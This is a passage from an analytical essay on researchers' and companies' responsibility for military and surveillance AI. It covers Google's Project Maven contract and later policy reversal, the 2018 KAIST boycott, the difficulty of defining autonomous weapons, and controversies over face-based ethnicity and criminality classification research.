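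In reverse tailoring, researchers replace a problem they can't solve with one they can. Robin, another student, had to define dangerous behavior. The police gave him a list of 43 situations, from suitcase bombs to drug deals, but an officer could not explain how to recognize bad intentions from the way people move. Robin adapted an algorithm that his department had used to track seagulls. The adapted version flagged anyone whose path differed markedly from most people's, and he left a future user to decide whether the difference mattered.

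The group published papers and never produced a working surveillance system. This is the best evidence in these studies for researchers' occasional private claim that they are spending the security budget on harmless science. But it is one project, and it was harmless only because the group failed to build the system. A later team could build what Robin designed, and his software would then send guards after people for walking unusually. The researchers' scruples did have some effect on the design, as they and the project's legal scholars decided to discard video within seconds of analyzing it.

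Their reason for applying was more ordinary. Robin said that they wrote grant proposals mainly to pay the doctoral students.

### Passing responsibility along

University research often goes through several hands before anyone uses it. *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) describes how an academic method for analyzing images might enter a free software library, then a company's product, and finally a power plant's system for spotting intruders. Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects. The engineers readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but nearly always thought somebody else in the chain should deal with it.

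People at the top of the chain emphasized how general their work was. One compared himself to someone who makes "a piece of equipment that makes pipe" and whose customer uses it to make gun barrels. An engineer in the middle, who assembled translation software from existing parts, did not accept full responsibility for the parts and said final responsibility lay with the client. Nearer the end, the technical lead at a company that sold virtual-reality services to defense clients was glad that program managers dealt with the users, because this let him "turn a blind eye" to some social questions. A researcher who worked for the military worried more about mathematical bias in weapons than about whom his customers would aim them at.

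Most of these people had a point, since the next person usually has more control. But if everyone accepts the argument, nobody is responsible. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls this a "nobody's fault" environment.

Some engineers also had more power than this way of talking implies. A client asked one team for software to track garment workers' movements. An engineer on the team watched the videos, saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night, and suspected the software would penalize them for resting. Her team kept delaying the project until the client gave up. She could do this because she had looked at the data, which many engineers further up the chain never see.

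### Researchers as "implicated subjects"

*The implicated scientist* (Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, 2026) considers researchers' responsibility in terms of their position. This avoids the difficulty of tracing a particular method to a particular weapon, which critics who want to hold researchers responsible usually try to do. The paper takes the term "implicated subject" from Michael Rothberg, who uses it for people who contribute to or benefit from a harmful system without controlling it or directly causing the harm.

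They argue that AI developed with military money and that military agencies influence its research agenda through grants. The technology companies that publish much of the field's research also work with armies and arms manufacturers. Researchers at Helsing, a German company that makes AI-enabled attack drones, publish at the main AI conferences. AI researchers in general gain funding, high salaries, travel and status. They conclude that these researchers are therefore implicated in the harm that AI weapons do, even if none of them has ever worked on one.

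Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia say that being implicated does not make researchers guilty. They ask researchers to discuss their position openly, organize, and refuse military money where they can. They ask those who can't refuse to examine how their work serves military aims and look for ways to "sabotage" those aims through collective action. They expect more from tenured professors than from students, and note that foreign students may run extra risks by protesting.

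They also expect academics to depend increasingly on military funds. As evidence they cite the amount that the Defense Department's AI-related commitments could eventually reach, which rose from $269 million in 2022 to $4.3 billion in 2023. Widder and colleagues cite a near tripling of actual spending over the same period, but neither figure shows how much went to universities.

The argument explains well why a researcher with no military grant might still have a reason to care, but it is much less useful for comparing people. Taxpayers also contribute to the armed forces and benefit from them, and Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia accept that most people are implicated in several harmful systems at once. A mathematician and a targeting engineer are both implicated, yet few critics would judge them alike. The argument also depends on the premise that military AI is mainly an instrument of oppression.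 A researcher who thinks her country's army deters invasions could agree that she is implicated and be proud of it.

### When distance is an excuse

The engineers who spoke to Widder and Nafus used a form of what could be called the distance argument, that the inventor of a general method is not responsible for what an army does with it because the method has many uses and she can't foresee or control most of them.

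One way to test this is with the criteria that *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes for dividing responsibility among the businesses in a supply chain: each one's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. The same criteria work for researchers.

The distance argument is sometimes sound. GAO found that the Army had spent about $289,000 over sixteen years on the theory of Riemann surfaces, a branch of pure mathematics, although its own laboratories saw no direct military use for the work. If a theorem from that project later helped someone design a radar, the mathematician would have contributed very little to the radar and could not have foreseen or prevented it. The Army's funding does not change this. An AI researcher who finds and publishes a slightly better way to train any neural network is in nearly the same position, though her work does slightly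 improve military systems along with civilian ones.

Funding weakens the argument when it changes the research. One test is whether the project would look different if a hospital had paid for it. Kai's geometry probably would not. But DARPA's Mind's Eye program, which Widder and colleagues trace to a 2010 call, sought a "smart camera" for unmanned ground vehicles that could recognize events such as a vehicle approaching a checkpoint. A researcher on that program would have taken both her problem and her standard of success from the military. She would also have known from the call what the results were for.

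A named end user weakens the "basic research" defense more than military funding does. A researcher who applies to a call that mentions artillery can't say that artillery was unforeseeable, and she can avoid contributing by not applying. If she replies that another laboratory would take the grant, she is defending the consequences of her choice and no longer denying that she contributes. The 1982 National Academies panel preferred a similar test, based on how close the research was to military application.

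Researchers can defend military grants better without the word "basic". A professor could say that she knows who funds her, that she would have chosen the same problem with civilian money, and that she publishes everything she finds, so hospitals can use it as easily as armies. She could argue that if she refused the grant, her students would lose their salaries, while the Pentagon could still read other people's papers. She might add that an elected government has good reasons to fund defense, and that she would rather it funded open science than secret work.

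The weak point in this defense is the grant proposal. If she promised that her method would help soldiers, she either meant it and shares responsibility for that help, or did not mean it and took public money on a false promise. She can avoid both charges by claiming only the remote military benefit she expects and describing the project to her colleagues in the same terms.

Refusing a military grant is much easier when another funder will replace it. After the military services disqualified projects in 1970, the government asked Congress to increase the National Science Foundation's budget so that the civilian agency could take over the best of them. Few researchers who turn down a military grant today can count on a replacement, and even critics of military funding depend on it. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, written with Widder and Suchman, Sireesh Gururaja thanks the military for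 partly funding his work, though not that project.

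## Project Maven and the KAIST boycott, 2018

A professor with a military grant can usually point to several people who stand between her research and the battlefield. In spring 2018, two groups objected to projects that were much closer to it. Google employees demanded that their company stop analyzing drone footage for the Pentagon. Academics from 30 countries threatened to cut ties with a South Korean university, the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), because it had opened a laboratory with an arms manufacturer.

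### The drone-footage contract

The Pentagon's drones record more video than its analysts can watch, so in 2017 it launched Project Maven to have software find and track people, vehicles and other objects in the footage. Google signed up that September. Google's contract ran through ECS Federal, a Virginia company, and The Intercept (2018) described this arrangement as an attempt at concealment.

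After the news came out in March 2018, Google played the project down. According to 9to5Google, it said it was providing open-source software that its cloud customers already had, to flag images in unclassified data for people to look at. Global News quotes the company as saying the technology was for "non-offensive uses only". Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, described the work as "low-res object identification" in *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud* (2018) and said the overall intent was to save lives.

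Google executives told staff that the contract was worth only $9 million. Emails that Gizmodo obtained showed a value closer to $15 million that could grow to $250 million, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly won't renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018). The Intercept reported that Google hoped for $250 million a year. Google had at least ten employees on the project and saw it as a way into other military and intelligence work.

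Google's technical description may have been accurate, but it did not answer the objection. Spotting a truck in drone footage harms nobody by itself, but an air force has to spot the truck before it can bomb it.

### "The business of war"

On April 4 the *New York Times* published a letter from Google employees to their chief executive, Sundar Pichai. They wrote that Google "should not be in the business of war" and asked him to cancel the contract and adopt a policy against such work. More than 3,100 people had signed by then, including dozens of senior engineers, according to eWeek's *Google Employees Asking Company to Withdraw From Pentagon AI Project* (2018). Gizmodo (2018) reported nearly 4,000 signatures in May.

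Google's defense relied on a distinction between surveillance and killing, which the employees rejected. Nextgov's *On AI and the military, researchers look to draw a line* quotes their view that helping the government with military surveillance, "and potentially lethal outcomes", was not acceptable. They also objected to a much wider range of military work than most AI researchers do in surveys. Taken literally, "the business of war" includes even logistics software. But people who disagreed about logistics could all sign the letter, because the contract concerned drones.

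More than 90 academics published a letter supporting the employees and calling for a treaty against autonomous weapons, according to Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract*. About a dozen employees resigned, or roughly one for every 330 who had signed the employees' own letter against the contract. Gizmodo called these the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision.

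Google defended the contract through May. On June 1, Greene told staff that the company would not renew it when it expired in March 2019 (Fortune, *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests*, 2018). She said the backlash had been bad for the company. The employees had asked Google to cancel the contract, but it finished the work it had promised and declined to seek more.

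### What Google promised in June 2018

Six days later Google published seven principles for AI, together with four kinds of application that it would not design or deploy:

- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, and anything else whose principal purpose is to injure people or directly help others to do so
- surveillance tools that break "internationally accepted norms"
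- technologies meant for ends that conflict with international law or human rights, as most countries understand them

In the same document, Google said it would keep working with governments and the military in many other areas, including cybersecurity, training, military recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

These rules might not have excluded Maven. Google had always said the project was meant to save lives, so it could have argued that injury was not the principal purpose. The surveillance rule depended on "internationally accepted norms" that Google did not list. The executives' promise to stay out of weapons was narrower than the employees' request that Google stay out of war, and it left the company room to sell the military most other things.

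Google withdrew from the bidding for JEDI, a large Pentagon cloud contract, in October 2018. But in December 2022 it won a share of a successor contract worth up to $9 billion (Copp and O'Brien, 2022, *Pentagon cloud contract to be shared by Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle*). Google's weapons pledge was still in force but did not prevent the deal, because cloud storage is not a weapon.

### Who took over the work

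The Pentagon replaced Google quickly. Data Center Dynamics reported that Microsoft began similar work on aerial footage in 2019 under contracts worth $30 million, and Amazon in 2020 for $20 million. Jack Poulson, who had resigned from Google in 2018 over a different project, found the contracts. TechForge (2019) reported in December that Palantir, a data-analysis company that works closely with the military, had also taken up Maven.

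Palantir has since become the main contractor. It builds the Maven Smart System, which combines drone video with many other sources and helps officers plan strikes.

| Date | Palantir's Maven contract | Users |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Up to $480 million over five years | |
| May 2025 | Raised by $795 million, to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029 | More than 20,000 |
| January 2026 | | About 50,000 |
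| September 2026 | | More than 100,000 |

The contract figures come from DefenseScoop's *'Growing demand' sparks DOD to raise Palantir's Maven contract* (2025), and the 2026 user numbers come from a Pentagon official quoted in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). The official linked the latest growth to the war in Iran. *Pentagon Expands Use of Palantir AI in New Defense Contract* (2026) also reports an expansion of roughly $100 million in late 2024 and a separate Army agreement for Palantir software that could reach $10 billion over a decade. In March 2026 the deputy defense secretary ordered officials to make Maven a "program of record", which gives it a regular place in the budget. The Pentagon then requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system for the 2027 fiscal year, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from CSIS, a Washington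 research institute.

These sums show that Maven still received funding after Google left. Microsoft started work on it in the same year that Google's contract ended, so any gap was short. The sums don't measure what Google gave up, because the contract values are ceilings that the Pentagon may never reach and the present system does far more than label drone footage. They also don't show that Maven grew because Google left.

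Still, the employees' demand concerned only their own company, and they succeeded. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, judged that activists had "temporarily paused, and perhaps lastingly complicated" relations between the US military and technology companies, though the complications ended before the pause did.

### How Google dropped the pledge

In February 2025 Google removed all four exclusions from its principles. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), it instead promised "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep its work in line with user goals, social responsibility, international law and human rights. James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, head of its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, explained the change in Google's *Responsible AI*.

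Their reasons were that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology as pervasive as mobile phones, that governments and international bodies had published common frameworks companies could rely on, and that countries were competing for leadership in AI. Manyika and Hassabis believed that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should therefore work together to build AI that "supports national security".

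Their statement does not use the word "weapons". They kept the substance of two old exclusions, since Google would still weigh benefits against risks and respect widely accepted principles of international law, but they dropped the promise to rule out some projects regardless of their benefits. An employee can fairly easily hold a company to "no weapons", but it is much harder to prove that executives misjudged whether benefits "substantially outweigh" risks, especially if the project is classified.

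By 2026, when Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models for any lawful purpose, staff had also lost much of their influence. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Beatrice Nolan, 2026), Laura Nolan, who had resigned over Maven, said the company had learned from 2018. It had shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organizing harder. Layoffs across the industry had weakened employees too.

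### Whether the staff abandoned a democratic government

Critics of Google's employees argued that democracies should lead in AI before Google adopted the argument itself. In late 2018 General Joseph Dunford, the highest-ranking US military officer, called it inexplicable that American companies would compromise to do business in China but would not work with their own armed forces. The industry analyst Anton Chuvakin told Nextgov that other countries would push ahead with military AI whatever the United States did, and that staying out could put the country at a fatal long-term disadvantage.

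The complaint is moral as well as strategic. An elected government answers to voters and courts, and its armed forces protect the people who refuse to help them. On this view, the refusers keep that protection and leave the unpleasant work to others, like the respectable citizens in Hughes's essay on dirty work. Engineers under an authoritarian government may be unable to refuse, so refusals weaken only one side.

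This accusation of favoring China was aimed at the wrong people, because any inconsistency in Google's position was its executives' doing. In August 2018 journalists revealed that Google was secretly developing a censored search engine for the Chinese market. Employees organized another open letter against the project, and Poulson resigned over it.

The employees could also reply that an election entitles a government to buy drones, but not to any particular engineer's labor. They had not been drafted, and the Pentagon could hire other companies, which it did. The freedom to decline such work is one thing that distinguishes their country from the ones Dunford worried about. Google also has staff and users around the world, many of whom have a different government.

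This reply depends on other people being willing to do the job, and signatories could have held either of two views. Some may have thought that analyzing drone footage was wrong for anyone. Palantir's arrival could not reassure them, and they had to accept that the armed forces would go without the analysis if their argument persuaded everybody. Others may have thought only that Google should stay out, because of its users' trust or its promises to staff. They could welcome a willing contractor, but had no objection to the work itself. The letter was compatible with both views, which helped it gather signatures but made it harder to defend afterwards.

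The complaint is much weaker against people who refuse only autonomous weapons. Even Chuvakin said he would probably draw the line at automated decisions to kill people.

### The KAIST boycott

The academics who confronted KAIST had drawn that narrower line. The university had recently opened a Research Center for the Convergence of National Defense and Artificial Intelligence with Hanwha Systems, a leading South Korean arms company. According to Fortune (2018), the local press expected software for "AI-based" missiles, unmanned submarines and armed quadcopters by the end of the year. The academics also distrusted Hanwha, which they said had developed cluster munitions and the SGR-A1 autonomous sentry robot.

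Toby Walsh, a professor of AI in Sydney, had been asking KAIST for an explanation since early March, according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university warned of boycott over 'killer robot' fears*. On April 4 he and more than 50 colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of modern machine learning, published the *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (2018). They said they would boycott all collaboration with any part of KAIST until its president assured them that the center would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control".

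Shin wrote back almost at once that KAIST had no intention of developing lethal autonomous weapons, and that the center would work on logistics, unmanned navigation and aviation training. Walsh consulted the other signatories, who accepted the assurance. The boycott was over by April 9 (Conn, 2018, *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute*).

The threat worked in five days, after a month of unanswered questions, but KAIST had little to give up. The signatories had not asked it to close the center or break with Hanwha. Shin had either promised not to do something he had never planned, if the press reports were wrong, or changed the center's program under pressure, if they were right. Nobody outside KAIST could tell which, because the agreement didn't provide for inspections.

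Benjamin Kuipers of the University of Michigan, who signed the boycott letter, called Shin's answer satisfactory but told Nextgov that an organization's intentions "can change at any time". Walsh, another signatory, considered the reply a success but doubted that anyone could keep meaningful control of an autonomous submarine on an underwater mission, according to IFLScience.

### Open letters and the landmine example

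The KAIST letter was the third on autonomous weapons that Walsh had initiated. The first, in July 2015, called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. More than 1,000 scientists and business leaders backed it at the start, and by 2020, according to Belfield, 4,500 AI and robotics researchers had signed it. The letter said that most AI researchers, like most chemists and biologists, had no wish to build weapons with their science. It added that they did not want others to tarnish the field by doing so, which might turn the public against AI as a whole.

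This argument is ethical boundary-work in Gieryn's sense. It presented the typical AI researcher as someone who does not make weapons, so that anyone who did would look like an exception and a danger to colleagues. It appeals to the profession's self-interest as well as its conscience.

In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published a pledge that went further than the 2015 letter, which had asked governments to act. More than 2,400 individuals promised not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. They also called for stigmatizing an arms race in such weapons. One signatory, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, cited landmines as a precedent. He said public shaming had led American companies to stop making landmines even though the United States never joined the treaty that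 bans them.

The landmine campaign is an encouraging example of what stigma can do without a law, but the comparison is imperfect. Its campaigners could show photographs of people who had lost legs, and everyone agreed on what a landmine was. Belfield notes that activists had no comparable figures on the harm from autonomous weapons, and couldn't get any until armies used them. They also had to persuade people to condemn a way of operating a weapon, which is much harder to show in a photograph.

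### Why "autonomous" is a hard place for a line

The usual definition of autonomous weapons is hard to apply when one system acquires functions gradually. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) cites United Nations guidance that describes such weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. In the following example, the first two stages resemble CSIS's description of the Maven Smart System, and the other three are hypothetical.

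1. The software finds a truck in drone video and draws a yellow box around it. An analyst checks the label.
2. The software ranks the aircraft that could hit the truck by distance, fuel and time to strike. An officer chooses one and orders the attack.
3. The software chooses the aircraft and prepares the attack. It proceeds only if the officer presses a button.
4. The software prepares the attack and gives the officer thirty seconds to cancel. It fires unless she stops it.
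5. The software fires, and the officer reads about it afterwards.

Almost everyone would call the weapon autonomous at stage 5 and not at stage 1. Stage 4 is disputed because the manufacturer can say that a person supervises every shot, but whenever the officer does nothing, the machine selects and attacks a target without further human action.

Stages 3 and 4 differ only in whether the system attacks when nobody responds. If ten recommendations arrive while the officer is on the telephone, a stage 3 system makes no attacks and a stage 4 system makes ten. A programmer could convert one system into the other in an afternoon, long after the people who built the truck detector had moved to other jobs. Those people contributed equally to both versions, so a pledge not to work on autonomous weapons gives them little guidance.

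Drawing the line between stages 3 and 4 doesn't solve the problem either, because human approval can be a formality. In an exercise series in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using the Maven Smart System matched the performance of a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000 people, according to CSIS. Commanders value needing fewer staff, but it also means that each remaining person has many more targets to consider. An officer who approves one recommendation a minute, without time to look at the evidence, contributes little judgment to the attacks.

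This is why campaigners ask for "meaningful" human control. The word excludes an officer who presses a button without thinking, but it leaves the standard without a definition that anyone can apply, because reasonable people can disagree about how many seconds, how much information and how much freedom to refuse would make control meaningful. According to a report carried by LexisNexis, Palantir says that its software does not make lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. That may be true of a system at stage 2 or 3, whether the officer has an hour or a few seconds to decide.

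A submarine out of radio contact cannot receive an operator's command to fire, so KAIST could have kept an operator on shore and still built a weapon that fires on its own. Most engineers in the RAND survey accepted force against unmanned weapons, where a mistake is less likely to kill somebody. A usable rule would have to consider the setting and the target as well as the human role.

### The UN talks in late 2026

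Governments have struggled with the same question since 2013, when the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to discuss autonomous weapons. The convention restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal.

At the review conference that ended in Geneva on November 21, 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the laws of war already cover these weapons. The conference therefore gave a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding.

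The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, called this a significant step forward, according to JURIST. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. After thirteen years, the states have agreed to write a text. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that the experts must still work out which weapons to ban and which only to regulate.

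Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as opponents of landmines did. When the convention's members failed to agree on a full landmine ban in the 1990s, willing governments negotiated the 1997 treaty elsewhere, without the United States, Russia or China. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might bind few of the states best able to build them. Researchers could then cite a published rule, but in the countries that stayed out they would still have to enforce it themselves, by refusing the work and thinking less of colleagues who did it.

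### How long the lines held

| Who drew the line | What it covered | What enforced it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google employees, April 2018 | Any part in "the business of war" | Resignations and bad publicity | Google left Maven in 2019 but never accepted the wider ban |
| Google's executives, June 2018 | Weapons and some surveillance | The executives' own judgment | Held on paper until February 2025 |
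| Academics outside KAIST, April 2018 | Autonomous weapons without meaningful human control | Loss of research partners | KAIST agreed within five days |
| Signatories of the July 2018 pledge | Lethal autonomous weapons | Each signatory's reputation | No end date |

Belfield attributes the activists' successes to a shared culture and to bargaining power, since companies were competing for a small supply of AI specialists. He opens with Hassabis's advice that researchers should "vote with their feet" because there were too few of them. Five years later Hassabis co-signed the statement explaining why Google had dropped its promise on weapons. That statement is compatible with the July 2018 pledge, which Hassabis had also signed, because the pledge forbids only lethal autonomous weapons.

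Employees' bargaining power was a strong sanction while it lasted, but using it took constant effort. In a message about the Chinese search engine, two Google employees complained that opposing one project after another amounted to "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". Written principles were supposed to spare employees that effort, but executives had written the principles and could change them without asking anyone. By 2025, executives also had less reason to fear how employees would respond.

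The academics had less leverage over KAIST, whose scientists they did not employ or work beside. Losing 50 distinguished collaborators would have embarrassed the university more than it would have hampered the laboratory. They obtained a narrow promise that required little of KAIST, which probably explains why the two sides agreed quickly and have not publicly disputed the agreement since. The academics could renew the boycott only if they learned that the center had violated the promise, and arms companies seldom publish what their laboratories are building.

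## Face recognition and surveillance research

Most of the research behind surveillance cameras is public, whereas nobody outside KAIST could check what its defense center was building. Surveillance research belongs to computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images and video. Researchers publish it in open conferences and journals, so anyone can read it and object. Since 2019 critics have objected loudly to a few projects, chiefly programs that recognize Uyghur faces or supposedly identify criminals by their appearance. But general methods for finding and following people in video are still treated as ordinary research.

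### How much vision research is about people

In *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (2023; final version in *Nature*, 2025), Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues tried to measure the ordinary part of this research. They collected more than 19,000 papers published by the field's leading conference between 1990 and 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cite them. Six members of the team read 100 papers and 100 patents and recorded the most personal kind of data that each one drew from images.

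| Data extracted | Papers | Patents |
|---|---|---|
| Body parts, mostly faces | 35% | 27% |
| Whole bodies | 36% | 38% |
| Places people use, such as homes and streets | 18% | 16% |
| Other traces of people, such as preferences | 1% | 5% |
| Unspecified | 9% | 13% |
| Nothing human | 1% | 1% |

The first four rows add up to the study's best-known result, that 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about people. That category is broad enough to include a paper that divided scenes into objects and used a picture of an office as its example. The share that dealt with bodies or body parts is a better guide, and it is still large, at 71% of papers and 65% of patents. The team also chose only papers that a patent had cited, so these figures describe only the part of the field that inventors find useful.

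For the larger collection, Kalluri and colleagues used software to label a patent as a surveillance patent if it contained any of 57 words and phrases, and then counted the papers that such patents cited. Half of the 664 patent-cited papers from the 1990s were cited by at least one surveillance patent, compared with 79% of the 2,327 from the 2010s. The number of papers cited by surveillance patents rose more than fivefold, from about 330 to about 1,840. It would still have risen 3.5-fold if the share had stayed at half, so most of the increase came from patents citing far more vision papers of every kind.

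Some of the 57 terms, such as "prisoner" and "license plate", fit the surveillance label well. But the list also includes "hand", "office", "street" and "pedestrian", so a patent for brakes that stop a car before it hits a pedestrian would count as surveillance. The team checked ten patents for each word and dropped unreliable words like "store". They call their totals a lower bound because they could search only the abstracts of some patents. But the broad terms inflate the totals, and it is hard to say which error is larger.

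The word list also weakens the claim that surveillance is a norm across the field. At 74% of institutions and in 83% of countries, most papers cited by patents led to surveillance patents, but a list broad enough to count car brakes as surveillance would flag nearly every institution and country. The hand-read sample and the papers' titles are better evidence that work on people is normal in computer vision. Researchers favored title words like "edge" and "surfaces" in the 1990s and had moved toward "person" and "action" by the 2010s.

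### What a patent citation proves

Inventors cite papers to describe existing techniques and sometimes to explain how their invention differs. Patent examiners add citations too. A citation is therefore good evidence that somebody considered the paper relevant, but it does not prove that the invention depends on the paper, that anyone built the invention, or that a police force bought it. Some patents are never used, and security agencies keep some systems secret instead of patenting them.

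Patents record what an invention is for in the inventors' own words. One patent that Kalluri and colleagues read proposed automated patrols of the US borders with Canada and Mexico. None of the 200 documents included a commitment that the data would stay entirely under the control of the person it described.

The team noticed that researchers often call people "objects". Some papers do so openly, including one that uses the word for both household items and human body parts. In others it is harder to spot. One paper on classifying objects never mentions humans in its text, but the categories listed in tiny type in a figure include "person" and "person sitting". Myra Cheng, one of the team, said in 404 Media's *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings* that this language makes it easier to separate a method from its consequences.

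Researchers may use one word for chairs and people simply because the same algorithm learns to find both from labeled examples. Whatever the reason, a reader who searches such a paper for ethical problems will find nothing about people.

### Papers that classify faces by ethnicity

In 2018 a team from two Chinese universities and Curtin University in Australia published an article on telling ethnic groups apart by their faces. IPVM, a publication that covers the video surveillance industry, describes the study in *PRC Minority Ethnicity Recognition Research Targeted Uyghurs, Breached Ethical Standards*. The team photographed 300 students at Dalian Minzu University, 100 each from the Uyghur, Tibetan and Korean minorities. Their program was 78% accurate using the part of the face containing the eyes, nose and mouth, while random guessing would be right a third of the time.

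The Chinese government has detained Uyghurs on a large scale in Xinjiang and says it is fighting terrorism. According to IPVM, Chinese police already use cameras that alert them when a Uyghur-looking person walks past. The article suggested that its results might help anthropologists, but also said that face recognition had great potential in border control and public security. Coda Story reported no evidence that Xinjiang's police or Chinese surveillance companies had directly applied the findings.

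Os Keyes, a graduate student, drew attention to the article on Twitter in May 2019. Yves Moreau, a computational geneticist at the Catholic University of Leuven in Belgium, then pressed the publisher, Wiley, to retract it. Wiley replied that the article was about a technology, not any application of it, and that face recognition research had relied mostly on white subjects and benefited from including others.

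The second point doesn't defend this research well, because the authors had reported that the regions they identified were unsuitable for general face recognition and useful only for recognizing ethnicity. It would be a good defense of an ordinary face recognition program, which may fail on faces unlike those it learned from. Wiley's first point is the distance argument that researchers make about military grants. It is weaker here than in most of those cases, because a program that outputs only a person's ethnicity has few uses that don't involve sorting people by ethnicity.

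Curtin University investigated and concluded in August 2021 that its professor Wanquan Liu had obtained neither informed consent nor the required ethics approval. The consent form sent to Wiley was unsigned and undated, and did not tell students that the study would identify ethnic groups. Liu resigned and took a chair at Sun Yat-sen University, one of the best in China. Curtin asked Wiley to retract the article. Wiley instead removed Curtin's name from it, according to a 2022 note published under the article's own title, *Facial feature discovery for ethnicity recognition*.

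The journal had already published an expression of concern, which warns readers about a paper without withdrawing it. In March 2024 it updated the notice with *Correction to "Expression of Concern"* (2024) but still did not retract the article. The notice is about when the team took the photographs and whether it reused a figure without permission. It does not mention the treatment of Uyghurs in China.

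### What the retraction campaign achieved

Moreau's campaign covers many more papers on DNA than on faces. *Nature*'s *Unethical studies on Chinese minority groups are being retracted* (2024) counted 96 papers that he and others had reported to publishers over about five years. By January 2024 publishers had retracted 12 and cleared seven, and most of the rest were still under investigation. In February one genetics journal retracted 18 more, bringing the total to 30, according to *Signs of forced consent* in the Brazilian science magazine *Pesquisa FAPESP*. *Nature* describes four papers on faces. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) retracted one because its data were no longer available and attached expressions of concern to two others. Wiley did not retract the fourth.

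The publishers retracted the 12 papers because they could not establish that the people studied had given informed consent, not because the papers helped the police. Moreau, who told IPVM that computer scientists had been "playing with fire in an arsenal", considers this reason sufficient. He also supports retraction because he thinks journals should deny credit to researchers who take part in a system of oppression.

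Editors can investigate consent much more easily than complicity, but consent is a poor test of what worries the critics. Abduweli Ayup, a Uyghur linguist imprisoned in Xinjiang, told *Nature* that he signed letters saying he gave blood freely, because a prisoner could not refuse. A careless editor would have accepted his signature as consent. A team could also photograph willing Uyghur volunteers in Germany, meet every rule on consent, and publish a program that works just as well in Xinjiang.

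Some editors went further than their publishers. Nine board members of the genetics journal resigned in 2021 over its slow response. David Curtis resigned the same year as editor-in-chief of another Wiley journal because he felt he could no longer judge submissions from China impartially. His resignation was scrupulous, but it also shows how this kind of stigma can harm careful scientists in China, since an editor who distrusts every Chinese consent form will treat their work the same way as work from a police laboratory in Xinjiang.

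Publishers have tightened their policies since 2019, and IEEE, which had no policy on informed consent, introduced one in 2020. These changes may have moved some of the work without ending it. Taipei Times (2024) quotes the view that controversial studies have shifted toward mid-ranking journals that do not specialize in forensic genetics. If so, researchers would still be publishing the same results, but with less prestige.

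### Predicting crime from a photograph

Critics won more quickly against software that was said to recognize criminals. In May 2020 Harrisburg University in Pennsylvania said that a team there could predict whether someone was a criminal from a picture of their face, with 80% accuracy and no racial bias. It said the team's paper would appear in a Springer Nature book and that the software was meant to help the police. In June the Coalition for Critical Technology published an open letter asking Springer Nature not to publish the paper and all publishers to refuse similar work. More than 1,000 researchers and other experts soon signed it. Springer Nature answered that it had already rejected the paper after peer review.

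The *Journal of Big Data* retracted an article similar to the Harrisburg paper, Hashemi and Hall's *Criminal tendency detection from facial images and the gender bias effect*. Other scientists had criticized its methods as flawed.

The coalition's letter combined a scientific objection with a moral one. Researchers don't have pictures of everyone who commits crimes, only of people who were arrested or convicted. In the United States, Black people are arrested and convicted at higher rates, partly because of how officers and courts treat them. A program trained on such pictures learns whom the justice system punishes. If the police then rely on it, they will arrest more people from the same groups, and the next program will have worse data. The signatories therefore argued that nobody could build an unbiased version.

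An editorial in *Nature* later that year, excerpted in The Living Library's *Facial-recognition research needs an ethical reckoning*, combined the two charges in one phrase, calling criminality a "scientifically and ethically dubious" way to classify faces. Other critics compared the work to phrenology, which Edinburgh's anatomists had also excluded as bad science.

### What would follow if the method worked

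Combining the charges works because a publisher can reject bad science without taking a political position. But the evidence for the scientific charge could change, and critics who rely on that charge alone would have to withdraw their objection if someone produced a better program.

Even a program that really detected future offenders would be of little use at 80% accuracy. Suppose that 100 people in a crowd of 10,000 will commit a serious crime, and that the program correctly classifies 80% of them and 80% of everyone else. It would flag 80 future criminals and 1,980 innocent people, so about 96% of those it flagged would be innocent. Greater accuracy would lower that percentage.

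Most critics would still object to the police watching or stopping people for features they were born with rather than for anything they had done. A defender might point out that insurers already charge young men more for car insurance on purely statistical grounds. But the police can take away someone's freedom, not just raise a price, so courts normally demand evidence of what that person did.

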